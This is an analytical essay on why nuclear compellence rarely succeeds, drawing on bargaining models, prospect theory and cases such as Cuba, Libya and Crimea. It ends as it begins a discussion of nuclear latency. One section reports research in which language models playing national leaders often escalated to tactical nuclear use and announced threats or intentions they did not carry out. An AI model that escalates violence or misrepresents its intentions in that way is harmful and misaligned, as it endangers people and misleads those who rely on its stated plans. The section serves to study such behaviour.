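B can expect 1 − *p* − *b* from a war and has 1 − *q* in peace. It prefers to attack only if 1 − *p* − *b* > 1 − *q*, which simplifies to

*q* > *p* + *b*.

If A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, neither side would gain by fighting, so neither can credibly threaten to start a war.

Now suppose A is weak, with a one in ten chance of winning a war, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. A is safe from attack as long as it holds no more than 0.15. It can credibly threaten to fight for more only if it holds less than 0.05.

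Suppose A then acquires a weapon. Using it does a further 0.5 of harm to B and 0.2 to A, but does not change who wins the war. If B expects A to use it when attacked, B will attack only if A holds more than 0.65. But A still gains nothing by using it to take territory. A can expect 0.05 from an ordinary war and −0.15 from one in which it uses the weapon, so it would fight without the weapon or not at all.

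| | Without the weapon | With the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A would fight for more if it holds less than | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B would attack if A holds more than | 0.15 | 0.65, if B expects A to use the weapon in defence |

The weapon can help A keep a share of 0.30 but cannot win A that share from B. Suppose A already holds 0.30. Without the weapon, B would attack, because it has 0.70 in peace and could expect 0.85 from a war. If B expects A to use the weapon, a war is worth only 0.35 to B, so it leaves A alone. But if A holds 0.10 and demands 0.30, B can safely refuse, because fighting would leave A worse off with or without the weapon.

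This result depends on the assumption that the weapon does not help A win. If it raised A's chance of victory by more than 0.2, A would gain by using it and could credibly demand more. Sechser and Fuhrmann's point about seizing territory therefore matters as much as their point about backlash.

Powell's own version produces the same pattern without a separate loss from using the weapon, because war itself destroys part of whatever the states are fighting over. If A has a one in ten chance of victory and war destroys half the territory's value, A would fight for more only if it held less than 0.05 of the territory, and B would attack only if A held more than 0.55. If war destroyed nothing, both limits would be 0.10. More destruction makes A's existing share safer and A less willing to fight for a larger one.

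Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each side could win, which explains why the stakes matter so much. Suppose using nuclear weapons would cost a state as much as losing two of its provinces. In a dispute over one province, that cost is twice what the state could win. If a country of fifty provinces is fighting for its existence, the same cost is only 4 percent of what it could lose.

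In the model, the weapon would do enough harm that B would be better off giving A a share of 0.60 than fighting a war in which A used it. If B were certain that refusal meant such a war, it should accept that deal, but A cannot make B certain just by announcing the threat. Fearon points out that states have an incentive to misrepresent how willing they are to fight, since looking more determined can win a better deal. A state that would never use nuclear weapons can make the same threat as one that would. Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, write that North Korea makes dozens of nuclear threats every month, and that threats which others dismiss as bluster neither deter nor coerce.

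### Whether a defeated state would retaliate

The limit of 0.65 holds only if B expects A to use the weapon after an attack. But retaliation would not bring back what A had lost. Once B has attacked, A faces the same choice as before, between 0.05 if it doesn't use the weapon and −0.15 if it does. If A acts only on this calculation, it will not retaliate. B can work this out in advance, so it will attack whenever A holds more than 0.15, and the weapon gives A no protection. A's loss from using the weapon therefore seems to undermine deterrence as much as compellence.

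B may hold back even if it is not certain that A will retaliate. If B thinks there is a 50% chance of retaliation, A is safe with up to 0.40, and even a 10% chance raises the limit from 0.15 to 0.20. But B still needs some reason to think A might retaliate when doing so would do A great harm and achieve nothing.

One reason is that a state facing destruction has little left to lose. Sanctions, isolation and a ruined reputation do serious harm to a country that expects to keep trading and making treaties, but not to one that is about to disappear. If A would normally lose 0.2 by using the weapon, and conquest would remove nine-tenths of that loss, only 0.02 remains. Retaliation still gains A nothing, but even a weak motive is now enough to make A retaliate.

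Revenge could be that motive. People often accept a loss to punish someone who has wronged them, and the survivors of a nuclear attack or an invasion would have an extreme grievance. If revenge were worth 0.05 to A's leaders, they would accept a loss of 0.02 to retaliate, but not a loss of 0.2. A state that demands a province faces the larger loss, and its leaders have less to avenge, because the target has only refused to give something up.

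These two motives strongly protect a state only against attacks that threaten its existence. After losing a distant island or a border district, a state still has its trade, its alliances and most of its people, so it would lose nearly the full 0.2 by using nuclear weapons. Consistent with this, nuclear-armed states have lost outlying land to attacks without responding with nuclear weapons.

A government can also arrange its retaliation before an attack, so that nobody in the capital has to make the decision afterwards. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach the president. Each British prime minister writes secret letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built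 a system called Perimeter, meant to let surviving officers order a launch after a strike had killed the leadership.

Some doubt remains because people still decide what the orders say. Sukin and Seitz note that Jeremy Corbyn said, while he led the British opposition, that he would not authorise the use of nuclear weapons as prime minister. If he had taken office, Britain would have had the same submarines and missiles, but an enemy would have had good reason to doubt that Britain would use them.

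A state could also automate a compellent threat, for example by building a machine that would launch missiles unless its neighbour handed over a province by Friday. This would solve the problem of credibility if the neighbour believed it. But the machine would start a nuclear war if the neighbour did nothing, whereas a machine built for deterrence stays idle as long as nothing happens. Any delay, misunderstanding or disbelief by the neighbour would be disastrous for both. The machine would also have to recognise compliance, which is harder to define than a nuclear explosion. If a leader could switch it off at the last minute, the credibility problem would return, because the neighbour could wait for him to do so.

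Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent can intend to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka described an agent that has excellent reasons to intend retaliation, because the intention prevents an attack, but would have compelling reasons not to retaliate if the attack came. He argued that a fully rational and morally good agent could not form this intention, and might first have to make itself less rational or less good.

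Kavka's later article *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) isolates the difficulty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person is then free not to drink. Kavka concluded that someone who knows there will be no reason to drink the toxin cannot intend to drink it, however large the reward for intending it.

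The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if intending to retaliate offers the best prospects, even allowing for the chance that deterrence fails, then it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence does fail. He changed his mind about threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that it is not rational to carry out a failed threat if doing so leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat.

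Neither position explains why deterrence should be easier than compellence. Gauthier's 1984 argument, if right, also applies to a threat made to gain a province, as long as the threat was worth making. If Kavka was right, a perfectly rational and good state could not sincerely make a threat to deter or to compel. The difference must come from the circumstances of real governments, above all how much they still have to lose and how angry they would be.

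### If using the weapon were cheap

A could also strike B without fighting a war for territory. Suppose A holds 0.10, demands more and is refused. If A then uses the weapon, it loses 0.2 and ends up with −0.10. B knows that A would do better to drop the demand.

Now suppose A would lose only 0.01 by using the weapon. A might carry out its threat just so that others would take its next one seriously, since a reputation for keeping its word could easily be worth more than 0.01. B would then have good reason to believe the threat. B would give up as much as 0.5 of the territory to avoid 0.5 of harm, which would raise A's share from 0.10 to 0.60. A could also begin with small strikes and promise to stop when B complied, because it would lose almost nothing by continuing.

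In the model, then, a destructive weapon can win large concessions if using it has few bad consequences for its owner. This assumes that B cannot retaliate and trusts A to stop, which the next section discusses. The result also means that the case against nuclear compellence depends on nuclear use continuing to have serious consequences for the user. If the taboo faded and other countries stopped punishing nuclear attacks, threats for gain would become easier to believe.

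### Running a risk of disaster

Schelling argued that a state can make a nuclear threat credible even if it would never choose to start a nuclear war, because it may still be willing to run some risk of one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state might put its nuclear forces on alert, move missiles forward, or send troops to a place where a clash could get out of hand. From then on, neither government fully controls what happens. *Threading the Needle*, an article on coercion between nuclear powers, describes how a commander might fire without permission as the fighting intensifies, or a leader might order a strike after misunderstanding events on the battlefield.

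Brinkmanship turns the dispute into a contest over who will tolerate more risk. Suppose again that A holds 0.10, and demands another 0.20. If B gives in, A will have 0.30. If the crisis ends in a war in which A uses the weapon, A can expect −0.15 and B 0.35. A would rather press its demand than back down as long as the risk of such a war is below 44 percent, but B would rather resist than concede only if the risk is below 36 percent. As the danger rises, B reaches its limit first, so A can gain territory even though it would never use the weapon on purpose.

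| Assumption | Highest risk A would accept | Highest risk B would accept | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the weapon costs A 0.2 | 44% | 36% | B |
| Using the weapon costs A 0.4 | 31% | 36% | A |
| Using it costs A 0.2, and B's retaliation costs A another 0.5 | 21% | 36% | A |

Kroenig attributes this advantage to states with larger arsenals, but the table shows that A can easily lose it. A has to back down if using the weapon would be twice as bad for A, or if B can strike back.

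In practice, neither side knows the other's limit. Powell built this uncertainty into the models in his *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), in which states take turns backing down or raising the risk a little further, each hoping the other will stop first. A less determined state can sometimes win the contest because its opponent cannot tell how far it would go.

Standard models of brinkmanship leave out almost everything about the two armies. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises. Sending a larger force puts more pressure on the opponent but also increases the risk of nuclear war. A leader who sends a small force to keep the crisis under control may therefore put too little pressure on the opponent.

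*Threading the Needle* argues that a state can sometimes manage this trade-off by threatening a limited conventional attack. The attack must be strong enough to defeat the opponent locally, but limited in location, targets, forces and duration. The state also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the opponent cannot credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons. Such a threat is easier to believe because the state would lose less by carrying it out and could take the thing in dispute. But the article predicts that opportunities will be rare, because the limits that keep a war small also make it harder to win. It also finds that states with more nuclear weapons tend to make escalatory threats as a last resort, contrary to what one would expect if their arsenals made them bold.

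The historical record suggests that leaders rarely use brinkmanship to get something they want. *Standoffs* finds significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of the crises behind its 41 failed threats, the Sino-Soviet conflict of 1969 and the Indian-Pakistani crisis of 2001–02. A nuclear monopoly also did not make challengers any readier to display or mobilise their forces. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to leaders' dislike of giving up control. A target that knows about this dislike has little reason to expect leaders to give up control.

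Both leaders tried to keep control in the Cuban missile crisis, the case most often cited as successful brinkmanship. Kennedy had his commanders make sure nobody would fire the American missiles in Turkey without his authorisation. Khrushchev ordered the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. These orders reduced the kind of risk that brinkmanship relies on.

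But the danger did not disappear, and it influenced both men. On 27 October an American reconnaissance aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet officer in Cuba had another shot down without Moscow's approval. A crisis between nuclear powers can create risk even when neither leader wants it. Deliberate brinkmanship is rare, which helps explain why nuclear-armed states win so few concessions, but its rarity does not show that it fails when tried. Fear of nuclear war helped move Khrushchev in 1962 and Mao in 1969.

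### Simulated crises between language models

Historical crises are few, so some researchers have turned to simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intentions but were free to act differently.

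In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model chose a tactical nuclear strike or something more extreme and the game then continued. The opponent de-escalated after only four of them, or 14 percent. In a broader count of 268 nuclear moves, including alerts and threats, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time.

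Payne calls this a failure of deterrence, and describes the nuclear moves as compellence because they gained territory. Under Schelling's definitions, however, the four cases out of 28 in which the opponent de-escalated measure how often nuclear force compelled, because de-escalating means stopping or undoing something already under way. Gaining territory by escalating further than the opponent, without its agreement, resembles brute force. We can learn little about deterrence from the count, because it does not count as successes the times an opponent was about to escalate but held back.

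The rules of the game also made compliance unlikely. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so de-escalating usually meant losing territory. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces and carried a risk of accidental escalation, but the scoring included no sanctions, isolation or hostile alliances, and so left out most of the consequences a real government would face for using nuclear weapons. The simulation therefore cannot show whether those consequences make nuclear threats hard to believe, but it does show that nuclear violence may fail to make an opponent yield even when the attacker is quite ready to use it.

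Following through on threats made little difference to whether they worked immediately. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games with no fixed deadline, but in every game where it would lose for good if it was behind when time ran out. In one such game, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This resembles the argument that a state facing destruction has little left to lose. The two sets of games are not fully comparable, because those with deadlines also had different scenarios, including some in which the players were told that their survival was in danger.

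A larger test suggests that the high rate of nuclear use is due in large part to the design of Payne's game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do in a crisis. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 percent of their answers. Even the model that recommended actual use most often did so only 1.9 percent of the time. Three models made nuclear choices more often when the question said that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The two statements always appeared together, so the danger to survival may not have caused the change on its own. Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on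 only 43 percent of the crisis questions. With so much variation between identical runs, four de-escalations in 28 turns are a rough estimate even of how these particular models behave.

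## Why the threatened side refuses

A target may take a nuclear threat seriously and still refuse to give in. One possible reason is that people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Another is that giving in may not make the target safe, because the side making the threat keeps its weapons and can make another demand.

### Keeping a province and gaining one

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. In their theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug, and these students typically wanted about $7 to part with it. Other students, who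 could choose between a mug and money, typically preferred the money once it exceeded about $3.

Suppose that losses count twice as much as gains, and that two countries each value a province at 10 units. Gaining it is worth 10 to the claimant, but losing it counts as 20 for the holder. War damage is also a loss, so it counts double for both. If each side expects to win, the claimant will fight only if it would suffer less than 5 units of damage, while the holder will fight if it would suffer less than 10. If the other country held the province, these limits would be reversed.

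People are more willing to gamble when facing a loss than when facing a gain. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 80 percent of respondents preferred the certain sum. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble. A threatened government can accept a certain loss by handing over a province, or refuse and gamble that the threat is a bluff.

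The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992) that loss aversion helps explain why deterring is easier than compelling. Gary Schaub's *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) applied prospect theory to Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), James Davis used the theory to work out when assurances suit an adversary that faces losses.

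Loss aversion can change who wins a contest of brinkmanship. In the earlier example, where A held 0.10 of a territory and demanded another 0.20, B gave way first. If losses count twice as much as gains, A accepts less risk, because it weighs a possible gain against a possible loss. The most risk B will accept stays the same, because conceding and fighting are both losses for B.

| Assumption | Highest risk A would accept | Highest risk B would accept | Who gives way first |
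|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses count equally | 44% | 36% | B |
| Losses count double | 29% | 36% | A |
| Losses count double, and A thinks B stole the disputed share | 44% | 36% | B |

In the last row, A regards 0.30 as rightfully its own, so backing down is a loss for A too. Many claimants see their claims this way. Argentina, for example, believed Britain had stolen the Falkland Islands in 1833. People also seem to get used to gains faster than they get over losses, so a recent conqueror and the former owner may both believe they are defending what is theirs. Loss aversion therefore favours the holder only if the claimant accepts that the holder owns what is in dispute.

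Perkovich writes that both "people and nations" try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, but the best evidence comes from individuals, who were mostly choosing between small or hypothetical sums of money. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* (2013), by Jeffrey Berejikian and Bryan Early, found that the United States government did better in trade disputes when it was trying to prevent a loss than when it was pursuing a gain, but trade disputes carry little risk of war. A closer test would give the same people deterrent and compellent threats over the same stakes, and change only which side held the disputed province.

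Some refusals are hard to explain by loss aversion. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* and held its 82 surviving crew members. The United States was trying to reverse a loss, while North Korea would have given up prisoners it had just taken. Yet North Korea kept them for eleven months, and freed them after an American general signed an apology he had disowned aloud moments before. In May 1975 Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, with about forty people aboard. It released them only after American forces attacked. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation.

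The United States probably cared more about the two crews than their captors did, but not enough to use nuclear weapons, and the captors could work that out.

Threats can also give the target something new to lose. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, in *Coercion and Provocation*, point out that a threat should weaken a target's resolve by making resistance more dangerous, but often seems to strengthen it. Their survey experiments found strong evidence of this effect, and weaker evidence that it comes from concern for honour, revenge and reputation. A government that hands over a province after an ultimatum also suffers public humiliation. One that obeys a deterrent threat can avoid the humiliation by saying it never meant to invade.

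### What compliance buys

Even a government without loss aversion may gain little by complying. A threatener that wins a province by threat alone still has its weapons, and it has learned that its target would rather give up land than risk an attack. It may therefore demand a second province, and there is no international police force to hold it to a promise to stop at one. A target that foresees this has to compare the danger of refusing now with everything it might lose over the years if it complies.

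Suppose again that a nuclear attack would do a country a thousand times as much harm as losing one province. Let *r* be the chance of an attack if the country refuses, *s* the chance of an attack even if it complies, and *c* the number of provinces it expects to lose in total by complying. It should comply only if

1,000 × (*r* − *s*) > *c*.

| What the target expects if it complies | *r* | *s* | *c* | 1,000 × (*r* − *s*) | Best choice |
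|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It loses one province and is then safe | 1% | 0 | 1 | 10 | Comply |
| More demands follow | 1% | 0 | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| An attack is almost as likely as before | 1% | 0.95% | 1 | 0.5 | Refuse |

Fear of further demands is a good reason to refuse only if the target doubts the threat. If an attack were certain to follow a refusal, a country of fifty provinces would do better to give up all fifty than to refuse. But if the target expects an attack whatever it does, making the threat more credible will not help the side making it, because the chance of attack after compliance (*s*) rises along with the chance of attack after refusal (*r*).

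The target could hand over one province and refuse the next demand. To justify refusing the first demand, it needs a reason to think that waiting would make matters worse.

The threatened side may refuse because the concession itself could weaken it. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. As Pauly notes, the region contained the country's border fortifications. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March, almost without a fight.

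Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, include the Sudetenland in their discussion of false assurances. In their model, threats are useful in most disputes because they help a state get a better deal within the range that both sides prefer to war. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, either because power is shifting or because neither side sees enough value in a compromise. A leader's public assurance is believable in the model because voters would punish the leader for breaking it, but fear of voters would not have restrained Hitler.

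Refusing early may also protect a state's reputation. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) models a target that may fight a war it expects to lose because it worries that looking like an easy victim would invite more demands. A threatener that understood this worry could still succeed by demanding less or offering something in return. But *Goliath's Curse* argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

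Sechser uses Finland as his example. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, fought the Winter War and lost about a tenth of its territory, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. Finland was easier to defend than the Baltic states, so the comparison does not prove that it would also have been annexed if it had agreed, but its fears were clearly reasonable.

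*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) offers a simpler explanation. A target that expects more demands whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. The paper also describes a 2016 study in which Sechser found that targets resisted more often when the threatener was nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. All three make future demands more likely, but the data cannot show whether the targets were thinking about future demands when they resisted.

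### Power and restraint in an experiment

Cebul and colleagues tested the role of assurances in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined that they were advising the US government in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands, which China calls Diaoyu. If the United States refused, China would harass American forces in the area.

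The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region. They also varied China's record, so that some respondents read that China had kept a territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more.

| Respondents' answers | Effect of a stronger China | Effect of China having kept its deal |
|---|---|---|
| China will act on its threat if the United States refuses (0 to 4) | +0.40 | None |
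| China will leave American forces alone if the United States complies (0 to 4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| The United States should resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

When China had a record of restraint, respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist, and they found its threat just as believable. When China was stronger, they believed its threat more and its assurance less. The effect on their belief in the threat was about twice as large, so they were more willing to concede to a stronger China. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power undermines assurances, but not that it makes coercion fail.

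Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could backfire when the target already finds the threat highly credible, because more power can then add little credibility, but they did not test this. The threat in their scenario was fairly mild, and the islands belonged to an ally. A government facing a nuclear threat to its own cities might weigh power and restraint differently.

### Making a threat and a promise together

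Pauly argues that the same steps often strengthen a threat and weaken the assurance. Massing troops on a border shows determination, but it can also be the first step of an invasion. Bringing allies into a sanctions campaign makes it more painful, but one ally may keep punishing the target after the others have got what they wanted. If a threatener ties several demands to one punishment, the target gets no relief for meeting just one of them.

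Some leaders want to punish a target after it complies. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, recommended air strikes on Cambodia after the *Mayaguez* crew was free, and said that "we should not give the impression that we will stop". Others intend to stop but fail. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. His order to hold back the bombers arrived too late, and they bombed the city while it was surrendering.

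Pauly studied how much assurances matter by examining attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He used archives, interviews and captured recordings to establish what each government believed shortly before it conceded or refused. These governments faced sanctions and conventional attack, not nuclear threats.

Iraq provides the most direct evidence, because we have recordings of Saddam Hussein's private talks with his advisers. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programmes by 1992, but the sanctions remained. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on these weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors the next year, although Saddam expected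 to be bombed for it.

Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain two decisions described in his book. Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002, and Iran scaled down its secret weapons work in 2003, although neither had received much assurance. A frightening enough threat can apparently win partial concessions even when the target has little faith that complying will spare it.

He also counts 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes, of which 15 brought some concession. That is a success rate of 71 percent, compared with the 18 to 31 percent he cites for American threats in general. But he counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a temporary one, while Sechser and Fuhrmann required full compliance, so his figure does not show that states give up weapons programmes more readily than territory.

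Pauly thinks targets care less about looking weak than Sechser's theory implies. Iraq and Libya tended to admit to secret work once they learned that their enemies already knew about it. He infers that they had feared giving those enemies new reasons to punish them. That may be right, but a government may also confess simply because further lying is pointless.

Assurance cannot make an excessive demand acceptable. *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that coercion often fails because policymakers make demands too severe for the threats behind them. For example, a dictator told to give up power gains little from a promise that nobody will attack his country afterwards.

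The Cuban missile crisis shows how a threat and a promise can work together. Kennedy threatened to invade Cuba but promised not to if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, so the Soviet Union could protect its ally by complying. Pauly cites research in Russian archives which found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept this promise even if the United States kept its missiles in Turkey.

### Libya's bargain and how it ended

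Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and soon began trying to get a nuclear weapon. American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, hitting one of his homes, after a terrorist attack on a Berlin nightclub, but he continued the programme. In Pauly's account, assurances had little to do with his decision at first. The United States wanted to overthrow him, so there was no deal to accept.

In the late 1990s Washington dropped that aim and began to separate its demands. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on Libya over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects, while separate American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and got relief from the UN sanctions.

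The threat to Libya grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Libya's foreign minister, President George W. Bush sent word that Qaddafi could get rid of his weapons of mass destruction or see them destroyed. Yet in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya agreed to pay between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with ten thousand uranium centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

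Secret talks on Libya's weapons began in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi's son Seif later said that his father suspected an ambush, in which the West would take his only deterrent and give him nothing for it. In October, American and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They showed Qaddafi's officials the evidence in private instead of announcing it, and Seif said this reassured his father that they were not looking for an excuse to attack.

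The Bush administration said Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's weapons because he feared sharing Saddam's fate. But when American troops captured Saddam in December, Qaddafi became more hesitant and asked for new assurances. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned him and promised a positive response if he was open about the weapons. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give them up.

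Threats still mattered, because sanctions had crippled Libya's oil industry and American troops had just overthrown another Arab dictator. Pauly has few Libyan documents and relies heavily on the recollections of negotiators who wanted to look good. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that Qaddafi needed both a threat and an assurance, but it cannot show how much each contributed.

Britain put its assurance to Libya in writing in 2006, when the two countries agreed not to use force against each other. In 2011, as Qaddafi's troops closed in on rebels in Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft, including American and British ones, attacked his army for months, and rebels killed him in October.

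Pauly found that the 2003 bargain played almost no part in the American decision to intervene. In the accounts he examined, none of President Barack Obama's senior advisers raised it at the decisive meeting, though some junior staff worried that other countries would conclude they needed nuclear weapons. There is no evidence that Bush and Blair were planning to attack Qaddafi when they made the deal. They may have meant what they said, but different leaders were in office when a rebellion that nobody had foreseen broke out.

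This makes Libya a strong example of how an assurance can fail even if it was sincere, but it does not show that nuclear weapons would have saved Qaddafi. Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but their scientists had struggled for decades and might never have built one. Continuing the programme could also have brought an attack much sooner. If Libya had obtained a bomb, NATO might well have stayed away, but the rebellion would still have threatened Qaddafi.

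North Korea said publicly in 2011 that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The other common warning is Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s. But Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death, so Libya's fate did not make such bargains impossible.

The United States withdrew from the agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions. When talks resumed in 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would do the same. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". In Brailovska's interview *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pauly says the current war has made Iran look much less like a success for such bargaining. Iran has expelled the international inspectors, and nobody outside the country can now verify the location of about 1,000 pounds of its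 highly enriched uranium.

### Why deterrence requires less trust

A government that obeys a demand not to cross a border keeps its army, land and weapons. If the threatener later breaks its promise, the government can fight back as well as it could before. A government that has surrendered its border forts or nuclear programme would be less able to resist. This is why Qaddafi needed much more reassurance than a ruler who only had to refrain from invading.

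A state that obeys a deterrent threat also reveals less, because the threatener cannot tell whether it ever meant to cross the border. A state that deters can keep its promise not to punish compliance by doing nothing, whereas a state that compels often has to end a blockade, lift sanctions or call off an attack already under way.

Deterrence still fails if the target expects a war anyway. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen on the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States would eventually fight China whatever it promised. Washington's later assurances did not change his mind, and he sent his army into Korea.

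## Ways in which destructive capability has brought gains

Some states and criminals have gained from their ability to destroy, but seldom by openly demanding something under threat of catastrophe. Some states have seized land and relied on their weapons to deter the owner from taking it back. Others have accepted payment for not building nuclear weapons, or have alarmed a powerful ally into helping them. Governments, kidnappers and hackers have also inflicted limited harm and offered to stop if their demands were met.

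### Taking first and deterring afterwards

A fait accompli lets a state make a deterrent threat instead of a compellent one. Once the state has seized a province overnight, the former owner would have to start any fighting to get it back.

In the earlier model, A held 0.10 of a territory and could not credibly demand another 0.20. Suppose A takes the 0.20 by surprise. Without the weapon, A can safely hold only 0.15, so B will attack to recover what it lost. If A has the weapon, B will hold back as long as it thinks A is at least 30 percent likely to use it. B may not think the chance is that high, since A's survival does not depend on land it has only just taken.

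The political scientist Dan Altman found in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) that states seized territory 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to cede any. Seizures thus made up about 90 percent of these gains. The counts do not show which method was more likely to work each time a state tried it. They also cover all states, so they cannot show how much nuclear weapons help. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his book *Taking Territory* adds that large conquests have declined since 1945 but small seizures have persisted. States used to start a war and then occupy a large area, whereas now they more often seize a small one and try to avoid a war.

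Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard example of success. Soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament on 27 February, and Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. According to the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of land, two million citizens and nearly all its navy, but suffered only one casualty. Putin said a year later that he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert.

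Nuclear weapons were only one reason nobody fought for Crimea. Russia already had a large naval base there, Ukraine's president had just fled, and the acting defence minister told his colleagues the country could field only about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers. Ukraine's leaders also feared that resistance would bring a full conventional invasion. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably mattered more to Western governments, which responded with sanctions and never seriously considered sending troops.

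Pakistan tried something similar at Kargil in 1999 and failed. Its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. India discovered them in May and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, losing more than 500 soldiers. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July and agreed to withdraw.

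Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have helped deter India from carrying the fighting across the Line of Control, though this is disputed. They did not protect the captured posts. Pakistan had also made deterrence harder by claiming that the intruders were Kashmiri militants, since it could hardly threaten nuclear war to defend positions it denied holding. India, unlike Ukraine in 2014, had a strong army nearby and nuclear weapons of its own.

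A fait accompli works only if the victim would rather accept the loss than fight, so the taker must first judge how much the victim will tolerate. In 2022 Russia tried to seize Kyiv and control the whole country, and Ukraine fought. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman called a miscalculated fait accompli probably the most likely path to an American war with Russia or China. He recommended stationing small "tripwire" forces on vulnerable land, as the Western powers did in West Berlin. A tripwire force cannot stop an invasion, but the attacker would have to start the fighting and kill its soldiers, which makes a wider war much more likely. The attacker also loses the advantage of surprise.

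### Being paid not to build

A state has nuclear latency when it could build nuclear weapons but has not. Such a state can offer to stop short of a bomb in return for money, technology or security. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe studied how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran bargained with superpowers in this way.

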